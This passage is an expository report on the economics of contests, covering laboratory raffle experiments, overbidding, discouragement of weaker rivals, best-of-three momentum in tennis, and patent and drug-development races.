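TopCoder and Kaggle record what people submit, but not how hard they worked on it. Laboratory experiments usually represent effort as money spent, so researchers can measure it exactly. Researchers can also set each contestant's ability and the number of rivals, which they can't do in a golf tournament.

In a typical experiment, students sit at computers and don't know who they are playing against. In each round, the computer pairs them at random and gives each an endowment of, say, 300 tokens. They can spend any part of it on raffle tickets for a prize of 200 tokens, and they keep whatever they don't spend. In an even contest, both students get the same number of tickets for each token. In an uneven one, the stronger student gets more. The computer then draws a winner and shows the result. There are often 30 rounds, after which the students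 exchange their tokens for cash.

In these experiments, effort is the amount a student spends on tickets, called the bid. Nobody can play badly because of nerves or a difficult course. But buying tickets isn't tiring, and the prizes are often tiny.

### Overbidding

The first experiment of this kind, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, had pairs of students compete for 8 dollars. In equilibrium each should have spent 2 dollars, but on average they spent significantly more, which economists call overbidding. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 studies of raffles between equals and found significant overbidding in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent, and the range was 10 to 256 percent. At the median, two players competing for 100 dollars would spend 43 dollars each instead of 25, and their average gain would shrink from 25 dollars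 to 7. In some of the studies, the average player lost money.

Overbidding is also common in all-pay auctions, but not in rank-order tournaments, where average effort is usually close to the prediction. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* suggests that the large role of luck in these tournaments may make people hold back. Another possible reason is that a player can win a tournament without making any effort, whereas a player without a ticket has almost no chance of winning a raffle.

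People's bids also differ much more than the theory predicts. Equal players in a raffle should all bid the same, but some bid almost nothing and others bid most of the prize's value. Sheremeta reports that people who dislike risk bid less, and that in one experiment women bid 25 percent more than men. The same person's bids vary from round to round, and people tend to bid more after a win. Average bids usually fall with practice but stay above the equilibrium.

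One explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. A student who doesn't understand the game might bid at random between zero and the whole endowment, which averages half the endowment. Sheremeta tested this in an earlier experiment in which four people competed for 120 tokens and should have bid 22.5 each. They bid 29.3 on average with an endowment of 60 tokens and 21.0 with an endowment of 40, close to the 30 and 20 that random bidding would produce. But people with a larger endowment may also bid more simply because they are richer.

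Across the 30 studies, overbidding was greater when the endowment was larger relative to the prize. The two studies without significant overbidding both capped bids below the value of the prize. Overbidding also grew with the number of contestants. In one experiment, it was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine.

Mistakes may persist because they cost little. If a rival bids 25 for a prize of 100, a bid of 25 earns an average of 25, and a bid of 50 still earns 16.7. A player who sees only wins and losses could take a long time to notice the difference. When experimenters divided the prize in proportion to the bids instead of drawing a winner, bids moved closer to the equilibrium. But this change also removed the pleasure of winning, as Sheremeta points out, so it doesn't show that mistakes caused the overbidding.

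Sheremeta tested the taste for winning more directly. After 30 rounds with a real prize, he asked people to bid for a prize of zero. Anyone who cared only about money should have bid nothing, but more than 40 percent bid something. Those who bid more for the zero prize also tended to bid more for the real one, though the correlation was only 0.31. Some of them may have bid for the zero prize because they thought the experimenter expected it, or because they were confused in both contests.

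Companies may overbid less than individual students do. Sheremeta reports that pairs of people who decided together bid 25 percent less than individuals, and that people bid less when they had earned the money they were bidding with. Companies usually set budgets as a group and spend money they had to earn or raise.

### Stronger and weaker opponents

Two experiments compared even pairs with pairs in which one person had about twice the ability of the other. Fonseca (2009) recruited 120 students in London for *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*. Sixty of them chose their bids simultaneously, as in the standard raffle, and half of these 60 were in even pairs. In the other pairs, the stronger player got seven tickets per token and the weaker got three. Everyone kept the same role for 30 rounds.

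March and Sahm, whose main result is given earlier in this report, ran their experiment with 192 students in Munich. In the uneven pairs, the stronger player got two tickets per token and the weaker player got one. The prize was worth 2 euros for the first 20 rounds and 10 euros for the last 10.

The table shows average bids in tokens, after players had had some practice. The last two columns show the change from an even pair.

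| Experiment and player | Predicted bid | Actual bid | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca, even pair | 50 | 85.4 | – | – |
| Fonseca, weaker | 42 | 61.4 | −16% | −28% |
| Fonseca, stronger | 42 | 62.1 | −16% | −27% |
| March and Sahm, low prize, even pair | 50 | 60.3 | – | – |
| March and Sahm, low prize, weaker | 44.4 | 54.0 | −11% | −10% |
| March and Sahm, low prize, stronger | 44.4 | 58.7 | −11% | −3% |
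| March and Sahm, high prize, even pair | 250 | 260.3 | – | – |
| March and Sahm, high prize, weaker | 222.2 | 191.2 | −11% | −27% |
| March and Sahm, high prize, stronger | 222.2 | 259.0 | −11% | 0% |

The weaker players bid less in all three comparisons, though without March and Sahm's adjustment for personal characteristics, the difference at the low prize could easily be due to chance. The stronger players also bid less in London, but hardly less in Munich. March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win and would be especially disappointed to lose. This is consistent with Fehr and Schmid's auctions, in which strong bidders gave up much of their advantage.

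The London students may have behaved differently because their prize was so small. March and Sahm point out that it was worth only 20 pence. The size of the advantage may also matter. March and Sahm cite a 2016 experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which stronger players kept up their effort when they were twice as able as their opponents, but both players reduced their effort when the stronger one was four times as able.

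Fonseca's results are less certain than they look because they have the same clustering problem as the golf studies. Each version of the experiment had three groups of ten students, who repeatedly faced the same few opponents. Fonseca's standard errors account for some students bidding more erratically than others, but not for a whole group's bids rising or falling together.

March and Sahm do allow for it, although they had only eight groups. The weaker players' large cut in bids at the high prize may also have been partly temporary. They bid 155 tokens on average in the first three rounds with that prize but 230 in the last three. By then, students in even pairs were bidding 256, so the gap had fallen to 10 percent, close to the prediction.

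March and Sahm had sorted the students beforehand by their willingness to take risks. The more cautious half played the weaker role for the first five high-prize rounds, and the less cautious half played it for the last five. The weaker players may have learned not to be discouraged, or cautious people may be more easily discouraged and practice made no difference.

Similar experiments don't always find that weaker contestants are discouraged. *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, by Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, compared two-person contests in which abilities, resources or possible outcomes were unequal. Overall effort was greatest when abilities were unequal, and the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. But March and Sahm report that weaker players in a 2016 experiment bid substantially less against an opponent twice as able.

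Discouragement can also occur when effort means working on a task rather than spending tokens. *A survey of experimental research* describes a 2012 experiment by Gill and Prowse in which people did a task one after the other. Those who went second worked less hard after seeing that the first person had done a lot.

### Dropouts and overworkers

Few of Fonseca's weaker players bid close to their average of 61 tokens. In the last ten rounds, 32 percent of their bids were 20 tokens or less, about 15 percent were above 140, and only 5 percent were between 61 and 80. Among evenly matched players, 9 percent of bids were 20 or less and 14 percent were above 140. Facing a stronger opponent made very low bids much more common but did not make very high bids rarer.

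The raffle model can't explain this, because it predicts that every weaker player will bid 42 tokens. In an all-pay auction, however, a weak bidder should sometimes stay out. The number of rivals may matter too. *A survey of experimental research* notes that people who valued the prize less bid more aggressively in one experiment with two-person auctions than in another with six-person auctions.

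Fonseca's other 60 students chose their bids in turn. In theory, a stronger player who went first should have bid 86 tokens, and the weaker player should then have bid nothing. Each token buys the stronger player 2.33 times as many tickets as it buys the weaker player, so 86 tokens buy the equivalent of 200 tickets. With a prize of 200 tokens, the weaker player's first ticket would then be worth slightly less than the token it costs.

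The stronger players bid only 64 tokens on average in the last ten rounds. The most profitable reply to 64 is about 23, but many weaker players bid almost nothing and many others bid far too much. Second movers in even pairs were also likely to outbid the first player or give up, so unequal ability isn't necessary to produce these two extremes. However, overbidding costs more against a stronger player, and Fonseca found that replies were less aggressive in uneven pairs.

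Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, also found a split between contestants of low and high ability when they tested how best to divide prize money. Average behaviour fitted the theory, which predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. But people with low ability made little or no effort, while those with high ability made more than the theory predicts.

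The dropouts are less surprising than the overworkers, because people of low ability also make almost no effort against several rivals in Moldovanu and Sela's model. But when people divide into these two groups, a small difference in ability can determine whether someone competes hard or makes almost no effort. An employer who saw only the average effort would miss this split and think the contest was working as intended.

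Fear of losing may contribute to dropping out. Sheremeta describes a 2008 experiment in which Kong measured how strongly people disliked losses and then had them bid in a raffle. Those who disliked losses more bid less, though even they bid more than the equilibrium amount.

### Handicaps and bid caps

If March and Sahm had counted only half of the stronger player's tickets, the contest would have been even. Comparing uneven with even pairs therefore gives an idea of how well a full handicap would work, provided players responded to it as they would to a naturally even match.

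At the high prize, even pairs bid a combined 521 tokens, 16 percent more than the 450 bid by uneven pairs. The model predicts 12.5 percent more. Almost all of the difference came from the weaker player. In Fonseca's experiment, even pairs bid a combined 171 tokens and uneven pairs 123, a difference of 38 percent compared with a predicted 19 percent. So a handicap might restore more effort than the model predicts.

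With the average bids in March and Sahm's uneven pairs, the stronger player has a 73 percent chance of winning, which a full handicap would reduce to 50 percent. Players who knew about the handicap might also react differently from the even pairs in these experiments, because a favourite who feels entitled to win could resent the handicap.

A cap on individual bids can raise total spending, even when it is meant to limit it. In the all-pay auction described earlier, one bidder valued the prize at 100 and the other at 50, and their bids added up to 37.5 on average. With a cap of 20, both would bid 20 and each would win half the time. Anyone who bid less would lose for certain, and even the weaker bidder gains 5 on average by bidding 20. Total spending would therefore rise to 40. Che and Gale published this idea in 1998 and warned against relying on it without tests.

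Sheremeta's comparison of endowments is a reason for caution about bid caps, because an endowment also limits how much people can bid. The equilibrium bid was only 22.5 tokens, so reducing the endowment from 60 tokens to 40 should have made no difference, but average bids fell by 28 percent. The contestants in this raffle were equal, so the result doesn't test the claim about unequal bidders. It does suggest that a cap could lower the bids of people who overbid by more than it raises the bids of people who were discouraged.

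### Head starts and money already spent

In the experiments so far, the experimenter decided who was stronger, but in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, a player could get ahead by spending early. The experiment involved 180 students in Abu Dhabi between November 2024 and May 2025. Two players bid for 20 dirhams (about 5 dollars) in two stages. The higher total won, and both players paid their full bids. Depending on the round, players learned between the stages their rival's exact first bid, only who was ahead, or only whether the rival had bid at least 5 or 10 dirhams.

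Each student played 20 such rounds, five with each kind of information. The kind of information made no measurable difference to total spending. The two players overbid only slightly, together spending 7 to 9 percent more than the prize was worth.

Suppose one player bids 10 dirhams in the first stage and the other bids nothing. The trailing player must spend 10 just to draw level, so in equilibrium both players should make no further bid half of the time. The table compares the predicted second-stage bids with those implied by the experiment's regressions for rounds in which players knew each other's exact first bids.

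| Second bid, in dirhams | Neither bid in the first stage | Leader is 10 dirhams ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard, predicted | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Laggard, estimated | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Leader, predicted | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Leader, estimated | 8.8 | 8.1 |

The laggard's bid falls by 7 percent instead of the predicted 25, mostly because people bid less than predicted in level contests. As the gap widens, the laggard's estimated second bid rises slightly until the gap is about 4 dirhams, and it drops below its starting level only when the gap reaches about 8.

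The laggard's average bid changes little because laggards also split into people who give up and people who bid more. The share who bid nothing more rises from about 18 percent in a level contest to 48 percent when they are 10 dirhams behind, close to the predicted 50 percent. Those who continue bid about 15 dirhams instead of 10.

Leaders depart much further from the prediction. Someone with a head start of 10 dirhams should bid less and save money, but the estimated bid hardly changes. Like the favourites in Munich, leaders may be reluctant to risk losing.

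These estimates are rough. Head starts and earlier spending explain only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in the size of second bids. The researchers also added their predictions about discouragement after registering the plan for the experiment, although the predictions came from the same model.

Money already spent also seemed to affect how much laggards spent next. With the size of the gap held constant, each extra dirham they spent in the first stage was associated with about half a dirham more in the second (standard error 0.21). In theory, first-stage spending should have made no difference, because it could not be recovered. The researchers interpret this as the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of spending more on something because one has already spent a lot on it. For leaders, the corresponding effect was close to zero.

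But the students chose their own first bids. Someone who enjoys winning, or who doesn't understand the game, may bid high in both stages without caring about the money already spent. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with assigned first bids to help separate these explanations.

Being behind may also affect whether rivals cooperate. *A survey of experimental research* describes a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which pairs often cooperated when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. Among pairs that didn't cooperate, the laggard showed signs of giving up.

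### Does overbidding cancel discouragement?

Whether overbidding changes the discouraging effect of a stronger rival depends partly on why people overbid. Suppose players compete in a raffle for a 100-dollar prize and value winning itself at another 50 dollars. Two equal players would then spend 37.5 dollars each instead of 25. If one were twice as able as the other, they would spend 33.3 dollars each instead of 22.2. Both amounts are higher by half, so the stronger rival still reduces spending by 11 percent.

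Mistakes, by contrast, shrink the discouragement effect, because people who bid at random pay no attention to their opponent. Suppose a quarter of players choose any bid from 0 to 100 at random, averaging 50, while the rest bid the equilibrium amount. The average bid would be about 31 in an even match and 29 in an uneven one, a drop of only 7 percent.

Weaker players in the experiments mostly bid more than theory predicts, but still less than players in even matches. In Fonseca's experiment, they bid 61 tokens against a stronger opponent, 28 percent less than the 85 that students bid in even pairs. Comparing their bids only with the theory would hide this discouragement, because 61 is more than the 50 tokens predicted even for an even match.

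When the prize was high in March and Sahm's experiment, students in even pairs bid 4 percent more than predicted, while the weaker players in uneven pairs bid 14 percent less than predicted.

The stronger players in Munich bid 17 percent more than the equilibrium for uneven pairs, enough to cancel the predicted fall and match the bids of students in even pairs. The leaders in Abu Dhabi also kept bidding when they should have eased off. The standard argument that the favourite eases off when the opponent becomes discouraged is wrong for these players.

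## Best-of-three matches and the effect of an early lead

In the best-of-three scholarship contest, Tom lost the first exam to Ruth, perhaps only through bad luck. How hard he should try in the second exam depends on what winning it is worth to him, and that depends on how hard the third would be.

### Solving the match backwards

Economists solve such contests by backward induction, working out the last round first and then using the answer to work out the round before it. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each round is a raffle (*r* = 1).

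At one-all, the third round is an ordinary raffle between equals, so each player spends 0.25 and gains 0.25 on average.

In the second round, the leader therefore has 0.75 at stake and the laggard only 0.25, just as Ruth had 750 dollars at stake and Tom 250. In a raffle with unequal stakes, each player's chance of winning, *p*, equals their share of the combined stakes, and each player again spends their stake times *p*(1 − *p*). The leader spends 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.141, and the laggard spends 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.047.

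Entering a round is worth what the player would have after losing it, plus the stake times *p*². Being one win ahead is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75², or 0.672, and being one behind is worth 0.016. Both players have the difference, 0.656, at stake in the first round.

| Score | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Leader's chance in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
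| 0–0 (level) | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 50% |
| 1–0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 75% |
| 1–1 (level) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

After the first round, the loser cuts spending by 71 percent and the winner cuts it slightly. If the score reaches one-all, both spend more in the third round than in either earlier round. The winner of the first round wins the match 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if both players always made the same effort. Three quarters of matches end in two rounds, compared with half under equal effort. When *r* is 0.5, only 56 percent end in two rounds.

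If each round is an all-pay auction instead of a raffle, the player who loses the first round gives up, because drawing level is worth nothing, and the leader needs only a token effort to win the match. Winning the first round is therefore worth the entire prize, so both players compete as hard as they would in a single-round contest, each putting in effort worth half the prize on average.

Konrad finds this mix of high-effort and low-effort rounds in many kinds of dynamic contest. Players compete for a better position, but the effort they expect to make later makes that position worth less. In a knockout tournament with raffle rounds, for example, a place in the final is worth a quarter of the winner's prize, even though equally able finalists each win half of the time. A lead is also more valuable because the player who is behind becomes discouraged, which is why players try so hard while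 the score is level.

A longer match doesn't necessarily lead to more effort. The two players together spend 0.5 in a single raffle and an average of 0.641 in a best-of-three match. The same backward calculation gives slightly lower totals for longer matches, 0.638 for a best-of-five and 0.631 for a best-of-seven. At two-nil in a best-of-five, the leader spends 0.014 and the laggard less than 0.001.

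Deng and colleagues prove that in a broad class of contests where the order of past wins doesn't matter, total effort stays well below the value of the prize, however long the match. A lucky win in the first round counts as much as a win in the latest one, so its effect never wears off. But if a tug-of-war has some chance of returning to the starting position after each round, total effort approaches the value of the prize as the lead needed to win grows. Deng and colleagues compare these resets to the changes in technology that cost Nokia its lead in mobile phones and Kodak its lead in film.

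The laggard may even fight harder than the leader when the penalty for losing is large and the contest can continue indefinitely. Konrad describes a tug-of-war, first studied by McAfee in 2000, in which the loss from defeat is larger than the gain from victory. A player one step from defeat then has more at stake than the rival, who is one step from victory. If each round is an all-pay auction, the rival can't expect to gain by pressing on, and the two may stay near the middle forever, making no effort. Deng and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper by Gelder in which a player facing a severe penalty can far outperform the front-runner after falling behind.

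### Stakes or confidence

Winning the first round of a best-of-three match can make a player more likely to win the second for two reasons. The win may increase the player's confidence, which economists call psychological momentum, or it may change the stakes and therefore how hard each player tries, which they call strategic momentum. The two explanations make different predictions when the score is one-all. The stakes are then equal, so strategic momentum predicts an even third round, while psychological momentum predicts an advantage for the player who has just won the second.

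Hidden differences in ability make strategic momentum harder to test. Suppose one tennis player has a 70 percent chance of winning every set, whatever the score. Then 58 percent of the matches will end in two sets, compared with 50 percent if the players were equal. When a match reaches one-all, the better player is equally likely to have won the first set or the second, so the winner of the second set has a 50 percent chance of winning the third. A researcher who thinks the players are equal will therefore see the pattern that strategic momentum predicts, even though neither player has changed their effort.

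In *Testing Contest Theory*, Malueg and Yates (2010) used betting odds to find professional tennis matches between equally skilled players. More of these matches ended in two sets than in three, and the third sets were even, as strategic momentum predicts. Small mistakes in the odds would matter little, though bookmakers can't know everything about a player's form on the day. If one player had a 60 percent chance of winning each set, 52 percent of matches would end in two sets, compared with 50 percent for equal players.

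Hidden differences are a bigger problem when a researcher estimates ability from rankings. Tennis Abstract's *A Quick Look at the Odds of Three-Setters* used a simple rankings-based model to predict that 44 percent of men's tour matches in 2014 would go to three sets. This was over 20 percent higher than the actual share, which was therefore below 37 percent. The article suggests that winning the first set may help a player win the second, and that opponents may be less equal than their rankings indicate. If ability alone explained the shortfall, the favourite in a typical match would need to win about 76 percent of sets instead of 67 percent.

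Even if momentum caused the whole shortfall, the raffle model would exaggerate its effect. The model predicts that 75 percent of matches between equals will end in two sets, but only about 64 percent of all these matches did, including the lopsided ones.

### Points won by luck

A more convincing test needs a lead that players got by chance. *Does Success Breed Success?* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) uses tennis balls that bounce very close to a line. Whether such a ball lands in or out is largely luck, but it changes a player's chance of winning the point. Gauriot and Page could therefore measure how winning one point affects the next without confusing that effect with skill.

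According to *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, Gauriot and Page's data covered 334,813 points in 3,561 professional matches from 2005 to 2009, with ball positions from the Hawk-Eye tracking system. They excluded points that could end a game, because the other player might serve next. Among men, winning a point raised the chance of winning the next by 7.2 percent in the sample of balls landing within 4 centimetres of a line, and by 5 percent in the sample of balls landing 2 to 6 centimetres away.

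The effect was larger when the score was level or nearly level, and disappeared when one player was far ahead, as at 4–0 or 5–0. This fits strategic momentum, because one more point changes little in a lopsided set. But a player may also gain more confidence from an important point, and Gauriot and Page couldn't tell which explanation was right. They found no effect among women, although the scoring within a set is the same, so stakes alone don't easily explain the results.

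Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, tried to separate the explanations in a laboratory experiment. They gave some people an early success at random in a contest that involved real work, and varied the rules to remove the strategic reasons for momentum. An early success made later success more likely, but they found no evidence that unequal stakes were responsible. People seemed to take the result as information about their relative ability. If so, a loser might give up less readily after learning that the loss was due to bad luck. Oxera cites the experiment when it suggests that detailed information about why people succeed or fail could reduce discouragement.

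Tennis also differs from the model because players tire. Oxera describes Nick Kyrgios's match against Jordan Thompson at Wimbledon in 2019. Kyrgios won a third set that lasted an hour and a quarter, which put him ahead by two sets to one. He then gave up the fourth, losing it 6–0 in 18 minutes, and won the fifth 6–1. Fabrice Santoro, also leading by two sets to one, did much the same against Marat Safin at the French Open in 2001 and said afterwards that he had needed 20 to 25 minutes of rest. In the model, effort in one round doesn't make effort in the next harder, so a leader has no reason to give up a round.

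Players sometimes quit a match for reasons that may have little to do with their chances of winning. In *Quitting When the Going Gets Tough*, Dai, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) analysed 328,515 men's professional matches. After losing the first set, players expected to win were more likely to quit than players expected to lose. The researchers compared players just either side of the line between favourite and underdog, whose real chances should be similar. They suggest that favourites quit to avoid the embarrassment of an unexpected defeat.

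### The best-of-three experiment

Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) measured effort directly in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*. Each of 108 students at Chapman University in California played 20 best-of-three contests against randomly chosen opponents. The students bid in every round for a final prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency. The contest had three versions, with 36 students in each.

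One version was the raffle match solved above. Another added a prize of 25 francs for winning each round, which gives the laggard something to gain immediately. The third kept these round prizes but lowered *r* to 0.4, so luck mattered more. In this third version, reaching the final round is worth 50 francs on average to each player, after subtracting bids. The leader therefore gets 125 francs from winning the second round and 50 from losing it, while the laggard gets 75 from winning and nothing from losing. Both have 75 francs at stake, so a difference between their bids would suggest that confidence, rather than the stakes, affected how much they bid.

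The table shows average bids in francs, using figures from *Best-of-Three Contests* (2010), an earlier version of the paper.

| | Raffle match, predicted | Actual | With round prizes, predicted | Actual | Round prizes and more luck, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 16.4 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Round 2, leader | 14.1 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 37.0 | 7.5 | 24.4 |
| Round 2, laggard | 4.7 | 23.5 | 13.2 | 28.1 | 7.5 | 23.3 |
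| Round 3, winner of round 2 | 25.0 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 25.3 |
| Round 3, loser of round 2 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 38.1 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Ended in two rounds | 75% | 61% | 63% | 58% | 50% | 51% |

In the second round, leaders bid significantly more than laggards in the first two versions, but not in the third, where the stakes were equal. In the third round, the player who had just won never bid significantly more than the one who had just lost. Mago and colleagues conclude that there was strategic momentum but no psychological momentum.

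But falling behind didn't make the laggards try less than before. In the raffle match, they raised their bids from 22.2 francs to 23.5, when they should have cut them from 16.4 to 4.7. The leaders raised their bids by more. Players in this version overbid so heavily that they lost an average of about 11 francs per contest instead of gaining 18.

Some of the gap between leaders and laggards may arise because people who usually bid high are more likely to win the first round and become leaders. This source of the gap should largely disappear at one-all, when both players have won once, and should be smaller when luck matters more. Habitual high bidders could therefore produce the same pattern as strategic momentum, just as hidden ability can in tennis.

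A rough calculation suggests this could matter a great deal. Differences in students' usual bids would produce the whole 5-franc gap in the raffle match if those bids had a standard deviation of about 10 francs. The published standard errors imply that first-round bids had a standard deviation of about 16 francs, though some of that variation came from individual students changing their bids. Mago and colleagues allow for differences between individuals in their regressions, but they assume those differences are unrelated to winning. It would be better to compare winners and losers who had faced the same pair of first-round bids, because only the computer's draw separated them.

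The prediction that the laggard gives up completely in all-pay rounds also fits the experimental evidence poorly. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* reports that a later best-of-three experiment with all-pay rounds had results qualitatively similar to those of Mago and colleagues.

An organiser who worries about discouragement could handicap whoever is ahead. Barbieri and Serena (2020), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, show that in a best-of-three Tullock contest, the handicaps that produce the most effort remove momentum entirely, so both players are equally likely to win each round whatever the score. This requires handicaps that change with the score. If the organiser has to fix them in advance, it is best to favour one player in the first round and the other in the second.

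### Slightly behind at half-time

Being behind might also make people try harder. Berger and Pope argued this in an influential 2011 paper on more than 60,000 professional and college basketball games. They argued that players treat the opponent's score as a target. People work harder when they are just short of a target than when they have just passed it, because falling short feels like a loss.

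*Does Losing Lead to Winning?* (Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2020) summarises Berger and Pope's results and tests them in other sports. Berger and Pope had found that in American professional basketball (the NBA), teams slightly behind at half-time were 5.8 to 8 percentage points more likely to win than teams slightly ahead. The effect in college games was smaller and not always statistically significant.

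Both studies used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in the results at a cutoff. In Australian football, each extra point of lead at half-time raises a team's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. If being behind has no effect on motivation, this trend should continue smoothly through a tied score. If being behind makes players try harder, teams that are slightly behind should win more often than the trend predicts.

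Klein Teeselink and colleagues found no such jump in Australian football, American football or rugby. In 14,945 matches from the top Australian league, being slightly behind lowered a team's chance of winning by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 2.4. They reproduced the basketball result for the NBA seasons that Berger and Pope had studied, with an even larger gain of 8.3 points, but found no significant effect in other NBA seasons, college games or the women's professional league.

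Across all the sports combined, the estimated gain was 1.2 percentage points and not statistically significant. In only the matches that nobody had analysed before, it was practically zero. The original NBA result was therefore probably a chance finding or specific to those seasons.

The design measures the effect of a tiny deficit, which hardly changes a team's chance of winning in a high-scoring sport, so the result doesn't show that falling behind is harmless. A tennis player who loses the first of three sets is in a much worse position. Klein Teeselink and colleagues left out low-scoring sports partly because even a one-point deficit in them is hard to overcome and more likely to discourage players.

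### Taking risks when behind

A laggard who can't win by working in the usual way may gamble instead of giving up. Suppose the scholarship depends on total marks, and Tom is 10 marks behind Ruth with one exam left. If they both study the whole syllabus, they will get the same mark on that exam and Tom will lose. If he instead spends the same time on a few topics that might come up, he has a 30 percent chance of scoring 20 marks more than Ruth on the exam and a 70 percent chance of scoring 20 fewer. His expected mark drops by 8, but his chance of winning the scholarship rises from zero to 30 percent.

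The laggard's average performance can therefore fall even if their effort does not. Ruth is ahead, so she has the opposite incentive and wants both of them to get predictable marks.

Luís Cabral analysed this choice for firms in a 2003 paper, *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*. In his model, two firms compete indefinitely, and each can choose a safe or a risky way of improving its position. He gives conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard takes the risk. The safe option might only keep the laggard in second place, so risky research can make sense for it even though such research usually fails and may look wasteful.

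Weightlifting makes such gambles visible because lifters must announce the weight before each attempt. They get three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts towards their total. A heavier weight is harder to lift but would move the lifter further up the ranking. Researchers can therefore compare the risk a lifter chose with the result, which they can't do with a golfer's score.

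*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero, examines risk taking in weightlifting competitions. Lifters took the greatest risks when they were just behind the leaders, and were more cautious when they were leading or much further back. This fits the idea that people gamble when a prize is within reach. For someone far behind, even the heaviest weight they could realistically lift may not be enough for a medal, and a failed attempt could lower their rank.

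Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters performed worse than expected when near the top, although they had more to gain there. A leader who fails under pressure can lose the lead even to a rival who has stopped trying to catch up.

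## Drug developers after a rival's success or failure

A company working on a new drug can stop at any time and spend the money on something else. If a rival is ahead in the race for a patent, the company has to decide whether its chance of catching up is worth the cost. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that the company may do best to quit at once, even if the rival is only a day ahead.

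### How a one-day lead can end a race

In their first model, two equally efficient firms pursue the same patent, and each pays a fixed amount for every month of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery in a given month is at first too small to justify that month's cost, but it grows with each month the firm has worked. A firm working alone would still expect to make a profit, but if both firms worked until one made the discovery, both would expect to lose money.

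Suppose one firm starts a day before the other. With enough experience, either firm would profit from continuing even if its rival never quit. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and then has no reason to leave. The follower hasn't reached it yet and would lose money by staying, so it quits. Both firms can work this out beforehand by backward induction, so the follower does best never to start.

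Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. The follower quits even though it would have had almost as good a chance as the leader of making the discovery first. It quits because it can never become the favourite while the leader gains experience just as fast.

### Overtaking and secrecy

A follower has more reason to compete if it might take the lead. Research may have two stages, such as finding a workable idea and then turning it into a patentable design. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage then has the better chance of winning the patent, and the former leader may quit. But if the costs are high enough or the odds poor enough, the follower still quits at the start.

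Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race, because the follower may catch up before the leader notices. In another of the 1983 models, a firm needs a fixed number of research steps to get the patent. In each period it can do nothing, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's progress only when the period ends. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further gets the patent, and if they are tied, each has an even chance.

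Suppose the patent is worth 100 million dollars, one step costs 5 million and two steps cost 15 million. The table shows what each firm spends on average, in millions, when the leader has one step left.

| Follower's position | Leader spends | Follower spends |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 15 | 15 |
| One step behind | 12 | 3 |
| Two or more steps behind | 5 | 0 |

When the firms are level, both hurry. A follower that is one step behind can catch up only if it hurries while the leader takes a single step. The leader hurries 70 percent of the time to prevent this, and the follower gives up 80 percent of the time. A follower two steps behind can't win, so it quits, and the leader can finish at the cheaper pace.

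The firms therefore spend most when they are level, as players did at one-all in the best-of-three raffle match. In longer races, too, a follower quits once it is two steps behind. A more valuable patent makes level firms compete hard for longer, but a follower two steps behind still quits. If the firms can check on each other twice as often, the follower stays in only when it is at most half a step behind. As the delay between checks approaches zero, even the smallest lead again decides the race.

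*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the 1983 paper and two by Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) among the models in which firms watch their rivals' progress and laggards become discouraged. Later economists modeled firms that observe their rivals less perfectly. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), for example, each competitor has private information that changes during the race.

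These models fit drug development only in part. Drug research has several stages, and companies usually know their rivals' progress because they have to register clinical trials publicly. But discovery is very uncertain, and a company that comes second can often still sell its drug. Fudenberg and colleagues warn that a follower's prospects would not fall to zero if discovery were uncertain enough and firms learned of each other's progress slowly.

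### What a company learns from a rival's result

When a rival's drug succeeds in a trial, a company developing a competing drug has probably lost some of the market. But if the two drugs work in similar ways, the company has also learned that its own approach can work. When the rival's drug fails, the market stays open, but the company's own drug may fail for the same reason.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, combine these two effects in a model with two firms. Each firm's drug has the same chance of success, *p*. With probability ρ, the two drugs share the same fate, and otherwise their results are independent. Once the rival's result is known, the company's own chance of success becomes

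$$\text{after a success: } \rho + (1-\rho)\,p \qquad\qquad \text{after a failure: } (1-\rho)\,p$$

Suppose *p* is 20 percent. A successful drug earns $1,000 million if it is the only one and $500 million if both succeed. The table shows what the company would earn on average, in millions of dollars, before paying for its trial.

| | Unrelated drugs (ρ = 0) | Similar drugs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
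| Before any news | 180 | 140 |
| After the rival succeeds | 100 | 300 |
| After the rival fails | 200 | 100 |

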